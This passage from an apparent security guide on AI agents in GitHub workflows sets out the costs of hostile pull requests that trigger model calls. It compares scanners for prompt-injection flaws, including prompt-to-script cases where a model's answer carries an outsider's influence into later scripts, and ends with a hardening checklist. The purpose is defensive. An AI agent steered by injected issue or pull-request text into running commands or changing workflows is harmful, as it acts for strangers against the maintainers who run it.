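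A run in which the model refused to write the long answer still cost $0.32, all of it for input. A hundred hostile pull requests would cost between $32, if the model refused every time, and $111, if it always complied. They would also use 400 minutes of runner time, at four minutes each. These are projections from single runs, and GitHub might slow down an account that opened so many pull requests.

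The sums are small for a company but may be a nuisance for a volunteer project. The attacker needs only a GitHub account, and a thousand pull requests would cost the project ten times as much. Removing the agent's tools doesn't help, because the project still pays for the model call. Isbarov and colleagues suggest limiting who may start the agent and checking the input's length before the call. Limiting the answer's length further should also help, since the answer accounts for $0.80 of the $1.11.

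TRIAGE can't restrict who opens issues, but it is cheap to run. Its model has no tools and gives a one-word answer in a single call, so reading an issue of the same maximum length would cost about $0.11 at these prices. Cutting the text to its first 8,000 characters would reduce this to between one and two cents, or less than $2 for a hundred hostile issues. Most bug reports should still contain enough text to choose a label.

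### What scanners find

A static scanner reads workflow files and looks for known mistakes without running anything. Wang and colleagues compared their own scanner, TaintAWI, with four others on the same 13,392 workflows:

| Scanner | Alerts | Confirmed cases found, out of 496 | Alerts per confirmed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 27 |
| Aikido's OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 23 |
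| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 20 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 13 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 1 |

Prompt Injection Scanner and Aikido's rules look mainly for outsiders' text that goes directly into an agent's prompt. CodeQL and Argus trace data through a workflow, and Wang and colleagues configured them to recognize which inputs of each action are prompts. None of the four tools followed the model's answer into later scripts, so they missed every prompt-to-script case. TaintAWI treats the answer as open to a stranger's influence whenever the prompt is, and it continues tracing from there.

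The comparison favours TaintAWI because the list of 496 cases comes from its own alerts. TaintAWI was therefore certain to score 496 out of 496, and flaws that only the other scanners found did not count. To estimate how much TaintAWI had missed, Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, 100 from each. Of these, 13 (about 3%) identified real flaws.

That rate is low, but the other four scanners raised more than 5,600 alerts that TaintAWI didn't. If the rate held for all of them, TaintAWI would have missed up to about 185 cases. The true number is probably lower, because several scanners may have flagged the same workflow. The estimate excludes flaws that every scanner missed. TaintAWI still seems clearly better for this type of flaw, though it doesn't catch every case.

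Taking access checks into account cut TaintAWI's alerts from 881 to 519. The researchers confirmed cases only among those 519, so the finding that no confirmed case was lost doesn't show that the excluded workflows are safe.

Scanners are fast enough to run on every change to a workflow file. TaintAWI took about 12 minutes to scan the whole collection, or roughly a twentieth of a second per workflow. GitHub rates the precision of its CodeQL rule for label gates as high, but a clean result doesn't show that the workflow checks which label somebody added.

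A scanner that reads only workflow files cannot detect whether an environment has reviewers, whether a template adds a trigger label or whether an agent's tool enforces its list of commands, so the tests from the four accounts have to check all three.

### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer should ask for a link to a test run or a setting for each item below, because the workflow file alone can't prove most of them. Maintainers should repeat the tests after any update to the agent or its action and any change to permissions, labels or branch rules.

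TRIAGE is ready when all of these are true:

- An outsider's new issue gets exactly one of the five labels, and nothing else in the repository changes.
- The log shows no job token permissions for `choose` beyond `metadata`, and only `issues: write` in addition for `label`.
- The model has no tools, and its key is the only secret in the `choose` job. FIX uses a different key.
- The `label` job takes the issue from the event and rejects the prepared answers `~fix`, two labels together and an empty answer.
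- None of the five labels starts another workflow.
- The workflow limits the length of the issue text and of the model's answer, and the provider account has a spending limit.

FIX is ready when all of these are true:

- Of the four test accounts, only the maintainer can start the agent. A rejected run fails again when a maintainer re-runs it.
- The saved request contains the marker words from before the trigger and none from after it. It contains no text that the maintainer couldn't see, and the agent has no tool for fetching the discussion again.
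- The agent's job has a read-only token and no secret that the task doesn't need. The job that pushes the branch contains no model.
- The agent can't run a command that its settings forbid, even when the workflow's own prompt asks for it.
- The write job rejects a prepared patch that changes workflow files or an agent's instructions.
- The job token opens the pull request, and the project's workflows wait until a maintainer approves them.
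- The person who asked for the fix can't merge it with only their own approval, unless the team has explicitly accepted this.
- The release workflow restores no build cache, and a marker file left by the agent's job doesn't appear in the release.
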